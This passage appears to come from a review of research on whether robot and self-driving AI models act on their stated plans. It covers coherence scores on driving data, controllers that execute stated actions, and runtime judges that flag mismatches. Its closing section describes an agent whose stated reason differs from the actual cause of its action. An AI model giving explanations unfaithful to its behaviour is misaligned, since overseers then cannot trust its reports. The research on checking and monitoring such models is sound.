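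Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested action selection with a learned world model, which generates an image of each action's predicted outcome. At 48 points in simulated kitchen tasks, they sampled 16 actions and carried out every one to see which succeeded. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9 per cent of the time, and a perfect choice would have succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time. A small vision-language model that judged progress from the predicted images reached only 66.7 per cent. At 42 of the 48 points, the 16 actions either all succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference. The result is a reason for caution about SEAL but does not test it, because this judge was much weaker than GPT-4o and checked progress on the task rather than fit with a stated plan.

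SEAL also takes computing time, averaging 147 milliseconds per step with one sample and 347 with ten. These averages spread the verifier's work over many steps. A single GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds, so a real robot would have to wait at least that long before starting each subgoal.

One way to avoid the delay is to check the robot's attempts during practice and train the policy on those that pass. Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, found that a robot's own verified attempts were about as efficient for further training as expert demonstrations. But a policy trained this way can still act against its plan, because nothing checks it while it runs.

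Actions can also be selected without using the agent's own words. The method in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) rephrases the user's instruction, samples actions for each version and scores the actions with a trained verifier. This can make a robot follow instructions more closely without making its explanations any truer to its behaviour.

### Scoring driving models against their words

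*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models' driving matches their stated actions. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second recordings from German roads, chosen for unusual conditions such as road closures, accidents, snow and high-speed overtaking.

The coherence score measures how well the text of a five-second plan matches the planned path. Each plan is divided into its first three seconds and its last two, with one speed action and one steering action for each part. A small language model matches the text for each action to the nearest label on a fixed list, such as "decelerate slightly" or "steer to the left". Fixed thresholds convert the planned path into labels from the same list. The score is the share of the four labels that match, and a plan is fully coherent if all four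 do.

Full coherence ranged from 3 per cent of scenarios for Molmo2-ER, a robotics model, to 50 per cent for NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of the ten models tested, but was fully coherent in only 14 per cent of scenarios. Full coherence is a strict standard, since a model that matched each of the four labels 75 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would match all four only 32 per cent of the time.

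The measure probably also underrates the Alpamayo models. Wagner and colleagues asked the general-purpose models to state all four actions but ran the driving models in their standard form, and Alpamayo usually writes a single sentence. A sentence such as "Nudge left" doesn't specify a speed, but the classifier always picks the nearest speed label anyway. Bends in the road also distort the steering labels, as they did in the left-or-right test by Manalu and colleagues.

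Removing the reasoning hardly affected driving quality. Wagner and colleagues scored paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for a path like an expert's, with up to 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed and up to 4 for ignoring the navigation instruction. Without reasoning, the average score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5, from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2 and from 3.13 to 3.30 for AutoVLA. They also increased the randomness of the Alpamayo models' text until it became nonsense, which reduced coherence much more than the driving score.

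They conclude that the actions depend only weakly on the reasoning. However, the paths can change even when the average score stays similar. In the text-editing tests, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text barely changed its path, but replacing the stated decision did change it.

### Driving the stated manoeuvre

Wagner and colleagues then discarded each model's path and drove its stated actions instead. They gave each label a fixed meaning, tuned on recordings of expert driving. Below 60 kilometres per hour, "decelerate slightly" means braking at 1.29 metres per second squared, and "steer to the left" means moving 3.29 metres sideways. A kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, turns these values into a path. If v is the speed, θ the heading, a the acceleration, δ the steering angle and B the distance between the axles, each step of length Δt (0.2 seconds)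 updates the car's motion as follows:

v(k+1) = v(k) + a(k) Δt

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + v(k) tan δ(k) Δt / B

A car travelling at 10 metres per second that decelerates slightly for five seconds therefore slows to about 3.6 metres per second. The table compares the driving scores for six of the ten models. Its last column leaves out ties.

| Model | Own path | Stated actions | How often the stated actions scored higher |
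|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |

Scores rose for eight of the ten models, although GPT-5.6 Luna's gain is smaller than the variation between its runs. Wagner and colleagues infer that when the words and the path disagree, the words are usually right. The new controller could also account for part of the gain, because it always produces a smooth path that a car can follow, whereas some of these models write coordinates as text, which tends to work badly. The models with the worst paths gained the most, as we would expect if the controller were responsible. Driving every scene with one fixed command, such as holding speed and going straight, would show how much the controller contributes by itself.

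The Alpamayo models scored worse after the exchange, probably because a few coarse commands discard detail that their decoders had got right. Even an expert's driving, reduced to these commands, scored only 5.93. All these scores come from planned paths, with no other traffic reacting to the car.

Having a separate controller carry out an agent's decisions is an established design. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes driving systems in which a language model chooses an action, such as stopping or yielding, and a conventional planner executes it. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, instead trained the planner to follow each stated decision about speed. This reduced contradictions to 1.8 per cent but did not guarantee agreement, because nothing enforces the decision once the car is driving.

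### When the plan is wrong

Enforcing a plan helps only if the plan is better than what the agent would have done anyway. Yu and colleagues checked 150 Alpamayo-1.5 explanations by hand and judged 100 of them sound. Among those 100, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched it, so following the text would probably have avoided some of the dangers. But 7 of the 150 explanations called for an unsafe manoeuvre, such as nudging left to overtake with a car coming the other way, and a controller that follows the text would carry out these plans too.

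Someone therefore has to check the plan as well as the action, and there is little time in a car for either. Alpamayo-1.5 plans a new path every tenth of a second. Yu and colleagues timed several judges on the simpler job of deciding whether one path matched its text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing an answer, took about 0.10 seconds but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching paths. With another judge, waiting for two flags in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 per cent. Yu and colleagues did not let any of these alarms control the car, so the study does not show whether acting on them would make driving safer.

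### Why the reasons stay unchecked

Enforcement makes the agent's actions match its plan, to the extent that the verifier or controller interprets the plan correctly. It can also make the whole system's behaviour depend on the plan, even if the model ignores its own text. For example, changing "decelerate" to "accelerate" changes what the controller does, and changing a subgoal changes which of SEAL's attempts will pass.

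Enforcing the plan does not make the agent disclose its reasons. SEAL's text contains only the steps of the task, with no reasons for GPT-4o to check. As Foutter and colleagues argue, matching actions to a plan is not enough for faithfulness. For example, an agent might respond to brake lights but write "Stopping for the pedestrian". The controller will stop the car, as the text requires. If an engineer corrected the sentence to name the brake lights, the car would stop in the same way, because the controller receives only the command to stop.
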